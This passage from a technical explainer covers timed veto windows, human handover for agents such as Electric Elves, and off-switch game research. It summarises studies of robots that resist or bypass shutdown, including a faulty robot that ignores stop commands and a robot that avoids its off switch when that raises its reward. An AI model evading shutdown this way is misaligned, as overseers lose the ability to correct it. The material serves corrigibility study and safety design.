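of operators have answered, and the controller decides in the remaining 14% of cases.

In the second case the delay only wastes electricity, at a steady 5 points a minute. The gain from waiting is still 10 points a minute, however long the operator has been silent, so the controller should wait without limit. The average wait is only 5 minutes and loses 25 points, half of what the better decision is worth. Scerri and colleagues conclude more generally that an agent that was right to hand over the decision has no reason to take it back if the loss from delay does not accelerate and the response rate stays constant.

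The third case keeps the steady cost but adds a 30% chance that the operator is absent and will never answer. Each silent minute now makes absence more likely, and the rate at which a silent operator answers falls:

h(T) = 0.2 × 0.7e^(−0.2T) / (0.7e^(−0.2T) + 0.3)

The chance per minute of an answer starts at 0.14 and falls to 0.1 after about 4.2 minutes. The operator is then as likely to be absent as present, and the expected gain and loss from waiting another minute are both 5 points, so the controller should decide. If the operator were certain to be present, the controller should wait without a limit, but because the operator was only probably present at the start, it should wait only about four minutes.

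The table gives the expected utility of several limits in each case.

| Case | Act at once | 4.2 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating cost | 50.0 | 73.4 | 78.4 | 76.4 | 75.0 |
| Steady cost | 50.0 | 64.3 | 71.6 | 74.5 | 75.0 |
| Steady cost, operator may be absent | 50.0 | 53.6 | 50.1 | 37.2 | Falls without end |

Mistakenly doubling the limit from 10 to 20 minutes loses 2 points in the first case and 13 in the third. The possibility of an absent operator matters more here than the exact penalty per minute, so a sensor that detects whether anyone is in the control room may help the controller more than a better estimate of W.

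### Using the rule in practice

The rule compares only one minute with the next, so it can be wrong when the answer rate rises later. People need time to read a notice, so hardly anyone answers in the first few seconds, and a controller following the rule literally would give up at once. Suppose the operator cannot answer for the first 3 minutes, then answers at a rate of 0.2 a minute. With the steady cost, waiting without a limit is worth 100 − 5 × (3 + 5) = 60 points, which is better than the 50 from acting immediately. If the operator cannot answer for the first 8 minutes, waiting is worth only 35, and the controller should act immediately. The designer therefore has to compare the total utility of different limits and use the stopping rule only after the answer rate has peaked.

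Plant staff can estimate h from the plant's log. If 40 notices are still open after 6 minutes and 4 of them are answered during the seventh, h is about 0.1 a minute in that minute. But if the controller stops waiting after five minutes, the log won't show how many notices would have been answered in the seventh, and staff could wrongly conclude that nobody answers late. They can avoid this by recording answers that arrive after the limit, or by sometimes allowing more time when a delay is harmless.

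Estimates of decision quality are harder to get, and how much they matter depends on the cost. In the first case above, doubling the gap from 50 to 100 doubles the best limit from 10 to 20 minutes. Scerri and colleagues often use an exponential cost, W = ωe^(ωt), in which ω controls how fast the cost grows. Setting the derivative to zero then gives

T = (1/ω)·ln[h·(Q_H − Q_A)/ω²]

With h = 0.2 and ω = 0.5, a gap of 50 gives a limit of 7.4 minutes and a gap of 100 gives 8.8. When harm accelerates this quickly, a designer can be wrong by a factor of two about the operator's advantage and still set nearly the right limit. The time to harm remains a ceiling whatever the result, because the utility calculation does not change how long a chiller takes to start.

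The model also treats each decision in isolation, which Scerri and colleagues list as a limitation. In practice, asking an operator about every decision can make none of the answers worth waiting for. An operator who handles four open notices in random order answers each one at roughly a quarter of the usual rate. With h at 0.05, waiting another minute in the steady case gains 2.5 points and loses 5, so the system should not wait for any of the four answers.

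### Actions that buy time

An agent nearing its time limit can act to gain more time instead of waiting on a silent human or relying on its own poor judgement. Friday, for example, could postpone the meeting. In the model, the value of such a D action is how long it delays the losses from waiting. The action also causes a loss of its own, such as inconvenience to the other people at the meeting. It is worth taking if it reduces the expected loss from waiting by more than the loss it causes.

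In the first worked case, the operator is still silent after 10 minutes and the cost is rising by 10 points a minute. The controller could cool the water on the remaining chillers by another degree, which is inside its margin, and suppose this moves the cost back by 6 minutes. The cost then rises by only 4 points a minute, and it takes another 6 minutes to get back to 10. The limit moves from 10 to 16 minutes. For an operator who has been silent so far, those 6 minutes are worth

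∫₀⁶ e^(−0.2u)·(6 − u) du ≈ 12.5 points

where u counts the minutes after the D action. The extra cooling is worthwhile if it costs less than that. The controller needs it only in the 14% of cases in which the operator has not answered, so its average price per notice is much lower.

Scerri and colleagues found that actions that buy time (D actions) help most when the human's response rate is neither very high nor very low, because the extra time is unnecessary if the human is about to answer and useless if no answer is coming. The best number of D actions depends on the costs and the response rate, and any number can be best under some conditions. The first D action usually makes a second less valuable because it slows the growth of the cost. Repeated changes also annoy people more, so the third change to a meeting time bothers them more than the earlier two.

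The agent has to plan these steps together. Almost 50 delays of 5 minutes add up to about four hours, though each one seemed to cause little disruption when Friday chose it. An agent that considers the whole sequence would account for the fact that a single long delay disturbs people only once. As in the drift problem, small steps accumulate, but here they add to people's annoyance rather than to the temperature.

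### When silence may mean agreement

The model only approximates a timed veto. In H(5)A, the agent asks an open question, and silence means only that it has no answer yet. A timed veto begins with a proposal, and an operator who has read it and agrees may do nothing, which the controller cannot distinguish from the operator being absent. The h in the stopping rule therefore has to be the rate of objections. This rate falls over time even if the operator never leaves the room, because the longer the silence lasts, the more likely it is that the operator has already read the proposal and accepted it.

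Suppose the operator reviews notices at 0.2 a minute and would refuse 1 in 10, and each refusal saves 500 points. An average review is then worth 50 points, the same as in the earlier cases. Among notices without an objection, the rate of new objections is

h(T) = 0.1 × 0.2e^(−0.2T) / (0.9 + 0.1e^(−0.2T))

If waiting loses a steady 5 points a minute, h(T) × 500 falls to that rate after about 3.7 minutes. With the same operator and the same loss rate, there was no limit on the wait when every review ended in an answer. By 3.7 minutes the operator has reviewed only 53% of the notices, so almost half of the bad proposals go through. No other window gives a better overall result with these values, because nine good proposals have to wait for every bad one.

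An optional "go ahead" button changes this. If operators press it when they agree, every review ends the wait. Silence then again means that nobody has reviewed the notice, so the controller can wait indefinitely, as in the second case. The net gain from asking rises from about 8 points per notice to 25. This assumes that operators read the notice before pressing the button and don't press it just to clear the screen.

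A more harmful mistake justifies a longer wait. If a refusal saves 5,000 points instead of 500, the best window without a button is about 15.5 minutes, by which time the operator has reviewed 95% of the notices. The best length for a veto window therefore depends heavily on how bad the worst proposals are, which is probably the number a designer knows least about.

### Electric Elves after the change

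The deployed agents chose their strategies with a *Markov decision process*, which models a situation as a set of states, with probabilities of moving between them and a reward or penalty for each step. A standard algorithm then works backwards to find the best action in every state. For each meeting, Friday's model had about 2,800 states, which recorded details such as the time, the user's location, any reply and how often the meeting had already moved. The rewards reflected the value of the meeting with and without the user. There were penalties for keeping people waiting, rescheduling and contacting the user, and contact by phone had a higher penalty than contact on a workstation. A fourth delay of the same meeting had an infinite penalty, so Friday could never repeat the 50 delays.

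Scerri and colleagues also used the simpler mathematical model to estimate the utility of each strategy for two kinds of meeting.

| Situation | A: act at once | H: wait indefinitely | HA: ask, then act | HDA: ask, buy time, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
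| Large meeting, user in the office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The user was an active participant in the small meeting and a passive one in the large meeting. Asking and then acting did well almost everywhere, but it added nothing when a passive participant was away, and buying time then made things worse. Waiting indefinitely produced enormous losses because the cost of waiting was exponential. No office meeting can do that much harm, and waiting indefinitely can be the best choice when the cost is steady, so the table is weaker evidence about H than about the other three columns.

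Friday followed the strategies that the model predicted, except for delays before it first asked and a slight discrepancy in one case. This confirms that the decision process implemented the model. It is weaker evidence that the model fits real people, because the process and the model use the same estimates of response times and costs.

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and their Friday agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were moved or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of those changes without the user. The agents also held auctions to choose presenters for seven research meetings. The software picked the presenter in five, and a person did so in the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

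Scerri and colleagues report that the agents never repeated any of the four failures after the redesign. The remaining mistakes were mostly minor, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. This is encouraging, but the evidence compares one system before and after a redesign in the developers' own research group, and no parallel group used the old version. The redesign also changed more than the time limits. Friday now took into account the harm a wrong cancellation would cause, and that alone could have prevented the mistake with the division director.

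The general decision process isn't always necessary. In the presenter auctions, the costs and the pattern of bids varied little from one auction to the next, so the developers replaced it with three lines of code that waited for the human team leader and then closed the auction. When they replayed three recorded auctions, the short program would have closed them with 26%, 20% and 23% of the available time left, compared with 25%, 14% and 29% for the original. A fixed rule like this would be less suitable for a user who walks from an office to a car park, because the rate at which they answer changes greatly.

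In other tests the developers varied the penalties for rescheduling and for waiting, and counted the states in which Friday would ask its user. Friday asked in the most states when the rescheduling penalty was intermediate. It could safely reschedule by itself when the penalty was low, and leave the meeting alone when the penalty was very high. The waiting penalty had a similar effect. When it was high, however, Friday stopped asking because the delay would be too harmful, even though its own decision was likely to be poor, so an agent that stops asking is not necessarily confident.

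The developers also generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers with different response rates and decision qualities. In 70% of the groups, the best strategy involved more than one transfer of control. When the penalty for waiting grew very slowly, it was usually best to ask the most capable decision-maker and wait. When it grew fast, most of the best strategies were to give that decision-maker a brief chance to respond and then take the decision back. Longer sequences of transfers were useful mainly between these extremes.

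Some users also changed their behaviour, arriving a minute or two early so that Friday would not treat them as late and postpone the meeting. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a later account of the project, lists privacy and social norms among its main lessons, along with the problem of when an agent should act alone. When people adapt to a time limit, the response times used to calculate it also change, so the limit needs checking again after a few months of use.

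### Constraints that users can set

Some users wanted guarantees that didn't depend on cost estimates. Scerri and colleagues gave them a tool to forbid or require particular actions and situations. Some used it to prohibit moving any meeting to lunchtime. Others prohibited Friday from acting alone in situations where they knew they would answer, such as at the start of a meeting when they were in the office.

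The agent's plan must give forbidden situations a probability of 0 and required ones a probability of 1. Friday had to look ahead to achieve this. If every available action in a situation is forbidden, the situation itself becomes forbidden, and so does any earlier action that might lead to it. When comparing plans, Friday first avoided anything forbidden, then met as many requirements as possible, and only then considered utility, so saving time could never justify a violation. The software could also detect when two constraints conflicted and alert the user.

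To measure the effect, the developers combined ten different constraints from all the users. These removed 1,180 of 2,760 states and cut the average number of usable actions in the remaining states from 3.3 to 2.5. They also reduced planning time by 28%, or by 53% in an enlarged version of the problem. But no single user was willing or able to supply ten constraints, and even all ten left many possible strategies, so the agent still needed its estimates for most decisions.

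Scerri and colleagues proved that their algorithm respects the constraints, but only in the world as the model represents it. If the model gives zero probability to an event that can happen, Friday can still end up in a forbidden situation. A cooling plant could use such constraints as an additional safeguard, but it would still need the limits outside the controller. For a timed veto, the most relevant constraint would be an operator's list of actions that the controller must never take just because a window has closed. Such a list protects against a badly estimated cost better than a longer window does.

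### Control of semi-autonomous cars

Friday could always make some decision, even a poor one. A car that hands control to its driver may not have that option, because the driver may be distracted and the road ahead may be more than the automation can handle. In *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein formally define systems that a human and an agent control together, and state the conditions required for whoever is in control to be able to act competently at all times.

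They divide the problem into an upper level, which plans the route, and a lower level, which handles each transfer of control between car and driver. The lower level uses a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a version of the earlier method for systems that cannot observe the true state and must keep a probability for each possible one. The absent operator in the third worked case is a small example. The controller cannot detect whether the operator is there, but after 4.2 minutes of silence the probability of absence has risen from 30% to 50%.

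Planning both levels together lets the car account for a transfer before it needs one. If a driver seems unlikely to respond, a route that the automation can complete alone may be better than a shorter one that requires a handover. Wray and colleagues thus address part of the waiting problem earlier, while the system can still avoid an urgent request. Similarly, a cooling plant could start its standby chiller before the only night-shift operator leaves for an inspection.

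## Why a chance to veto can make a system safer

To use the stopping rule, a designer has to know how much better the operator's decision is than the controller's. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) derives that advantage from the fact that the human knows what an action is worth and the machine is uncertain. The paper studies robots that might prevent people from switching them off. Even a robot with a harmless goal, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is switched off. The game shows when the robot has a better reason to leave the switch working, and the same calculation gives the value of a veto in a cooling plant.

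### The off-switch game

The game has a human, a robot and one action that the robot could take. The action is worth U to the human, and U may be positive or negative. The human knows U. The robot has only a probability distribution over U, but it aims for the best outcome for the human. The robot moves first and can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

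| Robot's choice | Human would allow the action | Human would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Announce and wait | U | 0 |

The game's announcement corresponds to the notice in the cooling plant, and its off switch to the "cancel" command. The human in the game always answers, so the game describes approval and the timed veto equally well.

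Suppose the human is rational, which here means allowing the action when U is at least 0 and stopping it otherwise. Waiting then yields U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, or max(U, 0), and its average value is E[max(U, 0)]. A robot that doesn't wait has to choose one course for all cases. Acting is worth E[U] on average and switching off is worth 0, so the best it can do is max(E[U], 0). The value of waiting is the difference:

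V = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

V is never negative. Because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. V is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes. If the robot is certain of U, V is zero, because a rational human would make the same choice as the robot. V is also zero if the robot is unsure how good the action is but certain that it is good.

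Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with a standard theorem of decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. The human's answer is valuable only if it depends on U, because otherwise it gives no information about U. If the switch were triggered at random, for example by lightning, and the action went ahead with probability p, waiting would be worth p × E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off.

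For example, suppose raising the water to 9 °C gains 10 points with probability 0.8 and loses 30 with probability 0.2.

- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points.
- With a perfect veto, the proposal is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 points.

Waiting is therefore worth 6 points, the expected loss from the bad cases. A perfect veto quadruples the proposal's expected value, even though the proposal was already good four times out of five and worth making on average.

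The robot's confidence matters as much as its average estimate. In this example the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 16. If the robot's estimate followed a bell curve with the same average, waiting would be worth 5.4 points at a standard deviation of 16, 0.8 at 4 and 0.01 at 1. A robot with a very narrow estimate would expect to gain almost nothing from waiting, even if the estimate was wrong.

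### Operators who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone. Showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the child can't judge its driving. To model less extreme cases, they assume that people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. The probability that the human allows the action is

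π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where β measures how error-prone the human is. At β = 0 the human is always right, and as β grows the answer approaches a coin toss. For the 9 °C proposal, waiting is worth 3.6 points at β = 10 and 1.0 at β = 30. With a coin toss it is worth −1, because stopping half the proposals at random halves the 2 points that the plant would have had.

For a robot whose estimate follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, they prove that

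V = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the chance of permission rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of having a human whose answers depend on U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is the loss from overruling the robot if the human's decision to overrule were unrelated to U. An error-prone human is therefore still worth asking if the robot is uncertain enough.

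The curve makes both kinds of mistake rise together, which doesn't fit every operator. An operator who is out of the room, for example, lets every bad proposal through but never blocks a good one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops both the curve and the bell-shaped estimate. There, the robot's best choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the human's chance of judging correctly in each case.

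Write d for the chance that the operator stops a bad action and f for the chance that the operator wrongly stops a good one. The 9 °C proposal with a veto is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − f) − 0.2 × 30 × (1 − d) = 2 + 6d − 8f

so the veto adds 6d − 8f to the 2 points from acting at once. The game has no timer and no charge for waiting. Extending it to a timed override takes two changes. The operator now has to stop the bad action before the window closes, so d becomes the chance of doing that in time, and c, the cost of the delay and of the operator's attention, comes off the total:

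V = 6d − 8f − c

The table uses f = 0.05 and c = 1.

| Chance of stopping a bad action in time (d) | Value of the window | Proposals that are bad and go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.0 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 10% |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 16% |
| 0 | −1.4 | 20% |

The window has a net benefit once d exceeds about 0.23. Below that, it may still prevent damage. At d = 0.2, bad changes fall from 20% of proposals to 16%, but the plant has a net loss of 0.2 points per proposal. A manager who wants the window anyway probably thinks a bad change does more than 30 points of harm, and should use that higher figure in the calculation. Lengthening the window raises both d and c, and the stopping rule is one way to balance them.

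Wrong refusals matter a lot here because good proposals outnumber bad ones. If f rises from 0.05 to 0.15, d has to rise by 0.13 to compensate. A wrong refusal can also be dangerous in itself, for example if the operator rejects the standby chiller after a pump failure.

The formula compares the window with acting at once, which is the right comparison only if acting at once is better than doing nothing. If the proposal is good only 70% of the time, acting at once is worth −2, so without a window the controller should leave the water at 7 °C. A timed veto with the same f and c is better than leaving it there only if d is above 0.37. A moderately attentive operator can therefore improve the result of a proposal that is already worth acting on, but may not be enough to justify one that is worse than doing nothing.

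Frequent questions burden the person who has to answer them. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, describe a household robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would rarely do anything unwanted, but its owner would soon stop using it. They conclude that a robot that takes this burden into account will sometimes act without asking, even when it is unsure. The same reasoning supports giving a system a margin within which it can act without asking.

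### Robots that are too sure

Wängberg and colleagues represent a mistaken human as someone who wants the opposite of what is good for them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon call this artificial in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), and object that the robot in that version never learns what the human likes. In their version, the human first sends the robot a list of comparisons, such as a preference for one amount of butter in a risotto over another. The robot estimates the human's tastes from the list, then decides whether to use a new recipe, keep the old one or let the human choose. The human's comparisons and final choice both contain random errors.

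If the human makes no errors, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. If the human makes errors and the robot is certain, deferring is never the best choice. If the human makes errors and the robot is uncertain, the best choice depends on whether the human's error or the robot's uncertainty is larger, as in the 6d − 8f calculation. When each message carries a penalty, a robot that is certain never defers, even to a perfect human, because the answer would tell it nothing new.

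Benavoli and colleagues point out that these conclusions depend only on whether the robot's estimate is a single value, so a robot that is certain behaves the same way whether it is right or wrong. They simulated 1,000 cases, each with 30 noisy comparisons, and tried four ways to estimate the human's preferences. The method that gave only a single best estimate, much as an ordinary neural network does, never led the robot to defer. The three methods that measured uncertainty led to similar decisions, so a rough measure of uncertainty was much better than none.

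Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it more uncertain than that made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell more sharply when it had more actions to choose from. Learning also removes the reason to wait because, as Gleave notes in a comment on the same post, a robot that has learned everything it can may have no uncertainty left. This is harmless if it has learned correctly, but a robot that is wrongly certain its owner loves vanilla ice cream won't revise that belief when the owner asks for chocolate.

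In the signalling game, both players start from the same correct prior, so the robot can't begin with a false picture of the human. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines robots that do. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a family of games, including the off-switch game, in which a robot learns a person's goals by interacting with them. Carey's robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half. In one run out of ten, a programming error reverses a sign in the robot's reward function, so it expects a gain of 54 where the true result is a loss of 50. The faulty robot then takes the risky option whatever the human recommends. As a result, 5% of all runs end in a loss of 50, which is enough to make the average negative even if every other run earns the maximum of 2.

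An off switch that the robot can ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores the command to stop for the same reason it ignored the recommendation. Carey then makes the stop command binding, so the human can recommend the safe option and shut the robot down if it does something else. This setup earns 1 in the 90% of runs without the error and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9.

The improvement disappears if the robot can bypass the point where the stop command works. Carey tried rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. A large reward made it shut down even when it was working properly, so it produced nothing. A reward exactly equal to what the robot would otherwise have earned worked only if avoiding the switch slightly lowered the robot's total reward. If avoiding the switch slightly raised the total, the robot avoided it. A later extension of the signalling game, *Why AI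 Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), also treats both causing its own shutdown and blocking shutdown as failures by the robot.

Carey concludes that obedience to a shutdown command should depend on one small verified module instead of on a correct reward function and prior. This supports using the separate enforcement layer described earlier. If a cooling controller can't reach the pumps until the veto window has closed, it has to wait even if it calculates that waiting isn't worthwhile. Designers can then use the value-of-waiting formula to decide whether to install the window, and the controller's incentives matter only to the extent that it can bypass the window.

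Repeated decisions create another problem, which Freedman and Gleave illustrate with a game of 100 rounds. The robot has two possible actions, one worth −1 and one worth 1, but doesn't know which is which. It proposes the bad one, and the human tells it to shut off. The robot now knows that this action is bad, so it does better by ignoring the command and staying on to try the other action in the remaining 99 rounds. They fix this by adding a third answer that rejects the proposal but leaves the robot running. For a cooling plant, this is a reason to have separate "cancel" and "stop everything" commands. If operators could refuse 9 °C only by stopping everything, they would lose all the controller's useful changes to block a single bad one.

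### What a safety case has to establish

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case that relies on a veto must show that the operator has information the system lacks, can detect an error in time, and receives a notice when an action is risky. The last condition requires the system's risk estimate to be reliable enough to trigger the notice.

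*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows why the operator's knowledge matters. In this version of the game, neither the human nor the machine sees everything. The paper proves two results, assuming a rational human and no penalty for asking. If the machine's observations contain everything relevant in the human's, the machine never needs to wait for the human. If the reverse is true, the machine can always wait without loss. An operator who sees only the controller's forecast has nothing to add to it, unlike one who knows that a customer will start a large computing job at 03:00.

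Between these extremes, waiting can lose value because the human doesn't know what the machine knows. In Garber and colleagues' example, a software assistant has obtained code to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
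|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks "shall I run it?" without naming the code type, the user's best rule is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1 on average. The best policy without further communication is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Under this policy, the assistant sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational user, even though they share the same objective.

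The conflict disappears if the assistant names the type of code every time it asks. The user can then allow the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones, which is worth (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that when one player can communicate everything it has observed, the other can make the decision alone. Giving the operator full information can therefore help as much as having a better operator. Partial improvements are less predictable. In some of their examples, the machine waits less often under the best joint policy when the human has more information or a limited message is allowed.

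Evidence about detection has to come from bad proposals, so a log of 200 sensible proposals that the operator reviewed and let through is little help in estimating d. The plant could insert some deliberately bad proposals, with the enforcement layer set to block them if nobody objects. If the operator stops 10 out of 20 in time, the best estimate of d is 0.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.27 to 0.73. The lower end is only just above 0.23, the value at which the window breaks even. The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as real ones, and should arrive on busy nights as well as quiet ones.

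The same tests should include good proposals, because an operator who vetoes too readily would also catch most of the bad ones. *Human Control* (2023) gives formal conditions under which a machine of this kind reliably shuts down when an attentive human would want it to. One is that the human never requests a needless shutdown. Another is that the machine has access to what the human has observed, which is hard to satisfy when the main reason for the veto is that the operator has information the machine lacks.

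A failure of the premise about risk estimates is the easiest to overlook because it leaves no notice in the log. Suppose the controller estimates a 2% chance that 9 °C is harmful, when the true figure is 20%. Even with a perfect operator, it calculates that asking would avoid an expected loss of only 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points but lose 1 point, so it acts without notice. With the true risk and d = 0.5, the window would have been worth 1.6 points. A controller that underestimated the operator, for example by assuming that d was 0.2, would also wrongly decide not to ask.

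A fixed margin protects against this, since 9 °C is 2 °C above the baseline whatever risk the controller estimates. It doesn't protect against dangerous changes inside the margin, so for those the safety case has to rely on the controller's estimate or on separate interlocks. Showing that an estimate is sound takes a lot of data. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of changes inside the margin are harmful, the plant would need about 150 in a row without harm.

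### How the operator and the system can fail together

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives an example in which each side behaves sensibly but an accident results. Its model extends *The Oversight Game* (2025), which concerns when to use limited human oversight, by giving each side private knowledge. In the example, a warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf with a fast, long-reach grasp. Its cameras and force sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the grasp will probably topple the stack, but the operator on the floor can't see this.

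In Tong's numbers, the grasp is worth 430 if the rack is sound and −840 if the bracket is damaged. The operator puts the chance of damage at 30%, so the grasp looks worthwhile:

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

The operator would step in only if the chance of damage seemed above about 34%. A question from the robot wouldn't affect that decision, because this operator treats questions as routine and learns nothing from them. Asking carries a penalty of 100, and the robot predicts that the operator would allow the grasp anyway, so it doesn't ask, and the stack falls.

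The failure disappears if the robot asks only when it has detected damage and the operator knows that it follows this rule. The question itself then reveals the danger, and an operator who cares about toppled stacks stops the grasp. The robot isn't sure that this operator does care, and gives it a probability of 0.5. Asking is still worth

0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96

points on average, compared with never asking. Nothing about the sensors, the operator's judgement or the rack has changed. The gain comes entirely from the shared understanding of what a question means.

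Without that understanding, the pair may still recover over time. With a damaged bracket, nine grasps in ten end in a toppled stack or a dropped item, neither of which happens with a sound rack in Tong's example, so the operator soon learns to suspect the robot's proposals, though only after at least one accident. Alternatively, the robot can keep asking after the operator ignores the first question. If the operator then realises what the question meant, they will answer the next one properly. Tong shows that this is better than never asking if the robot assigns a high enough probability to the operator wanting to stop the grasp, and if it values future rounds enough to justify a question that has no effect in the present one.

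A timed veto fixes only part of this problem. The cooling controller has to send a notice for 9 °C even if it expects nobody to object, so it can't stay silent outside the margin as the robot did. But the operator may still treat the notice as routine, particularly after two hundred sensible ones. Tong suggests making questions scarce so that they carry information. A plant that needs many routine notices could instead mark the few that the controller sends because it has detected a sign of danger, as long as the mark is used for nothing else.

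Shared equipment is a more ordinary cause of joint failure. Suppose half of the cooling plant's bad proposals come from things the operator can see, such as a delivery blocking an air vent, and the operator stops 90% of these. The other half come from a faulty sensor that feeds both the controller and the operator's screen, and the operator stops only 10% of these. The average d is 0.5, so the window is worth 1.6 points.

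Engineers then add a camera that lets the controller detect blocked vents, and the first kind of bad proposal disappears. Now 90% of proposals are good and 10% are bad, and the operator stops only a tenth of the bad ones. The value of the window becomes

0.1 × 30 × 0.1 − 0.9 × 10 × 0.05 − 1 = −1.15

The plant is better off overall, because acting at once is now worth 6 points. But the window is no longer worth the delay, although the operator is as skilled and attentive as before. The plant would miss this if it relied on a d measured before the upgrade, so it has to repeat its tests whenever the controller improves. To make the operator's veto valuable again, it could install a thermometer that the controller doesn't use.

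If notices depend on the controller's own estimate of risk, a faulty sensor that reads too low can make a dangerous change look safe, and the controller may send no notice. If it does send one, the operator sees the same low reading on the screen and is reassured. The controller and the operator therefore tend to err together, just as a controller and its automated check do when they share a sensor. The operator may also miss errors because the controller is usually right, and experiments on automation bias show how often that happens.

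## What the system does when nobody answers

The override window for the 9 °C proposal closes at 02:10, and nobody has answered. The operator may have read the notice and agreed, fallen asleep, or gone to inspect a leaking pump. The controller cannot distinguish these cases, but it still has to choose one of four options.

When nobody answers, the system can *proceed* and raise the water to 9 °C, much as the Electric Elves agents rescheduled meetings when their users stayed silent. It can *hold* the water at 7 °C. It can *move to a safe state*, for example by starting extra cooling or moving computing work to another building. Or it can *ask another person*, such as the shift manager, and start a new window.

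Asking another person, such as the shift manager, postpones the choice, because that person may not answer either. Every list of people to call therefore has to end in one of the other three defaults.

### Proceeding or holding

The familiar proposal gains 10 points with probability 0.8 and loses 30 with probability 0.2. A rational operator, who allows good changes and stops bad ones, answers with probability r. For now, we assume that r is the same for good and bad changes, and that holding neither gains nor loses anything.

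If the default is to proceed, every good change goes ahead, and a bad one goes ahead only when nobody answers:

0.8 × 10 − (1 − r) × 0.2 × 30 = 2 + 6r

If the default is to hold, the operator stops every bad change or leaves it undone, but good changes happen only when the operator answers:

r × 0.8 × 10 = 8r

Proceeding is better by 2(1 − r), which is positive for every r below 1. If the chance of loss rises to 0.3, proceeding is worth 9r − 2 and holding is worth 7r, so holding is better by 2(1 − r).

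| Chance of an answer (r) | Proceed, 0.2 chance of loss | Hold, 0.2 chance of loss | Proceed, 0.3 chance of loss | Hold, 0.3 chance of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The operator's reliability affects how much the choice of default matters, but not which default is better. The wrong default loses 0.2 points per proposal with an operator who answers 90% of notices, and 1.8 points with one who answers 10%. The better default changes when the chance of loss passes 0.25, where the expected gain and loss are equal.

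The reason is that both defaults give the same result whenever somebody answers, so only the unanswered notices count. In general,

value of proceeding − value of holding = Pr(S) × (E[U | S] − E[H | S])

where S means that nobody answered, U is the value of the action and H is the value of holding. The default should therefore follow the expected value of the action given silence, compared with the expected value of the alternatives given the same silence. In the table, silence was unrelated to the quality of the proposal, so the average over unanswered notices was the same as the average over all of them.

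In a real plant it often isn't. Suppose 800 of every 1,000 notices arrive on quiet nights, when the operator answers 95% of them and 10% of the proposals are harmful. The other 200 arrive when something has gone wrong. The operator then answers only 40%, and 60% of the proposals are harmful because the controller's forecasts no longer fit the plant. Overall, 20% of proposals are harmful, as in the original example. But of the 160 unanswered notices, 40 come from quiet nights and 120 from bad ones, and 76 of the 160 propose something harmful. An unanswered proposal is worth

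(84 × 10 − 76 × 30) / 160 = −9 points

so the controller should hold, even though the average proposal is worth +2. A designer who looked only at the average would choose the wrong default. To get the right figure, staff can go through a sample of unanswered notices the next morning and count how many they would have refused.

The default also changes how people answer. Operators who know that the controller will proceed anyway have little reason to press "go ahead", so r may drop as soon as the plant changes its default from holding to proceeding. Measurements made under one default may not apply to the other.

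### When holding does harm

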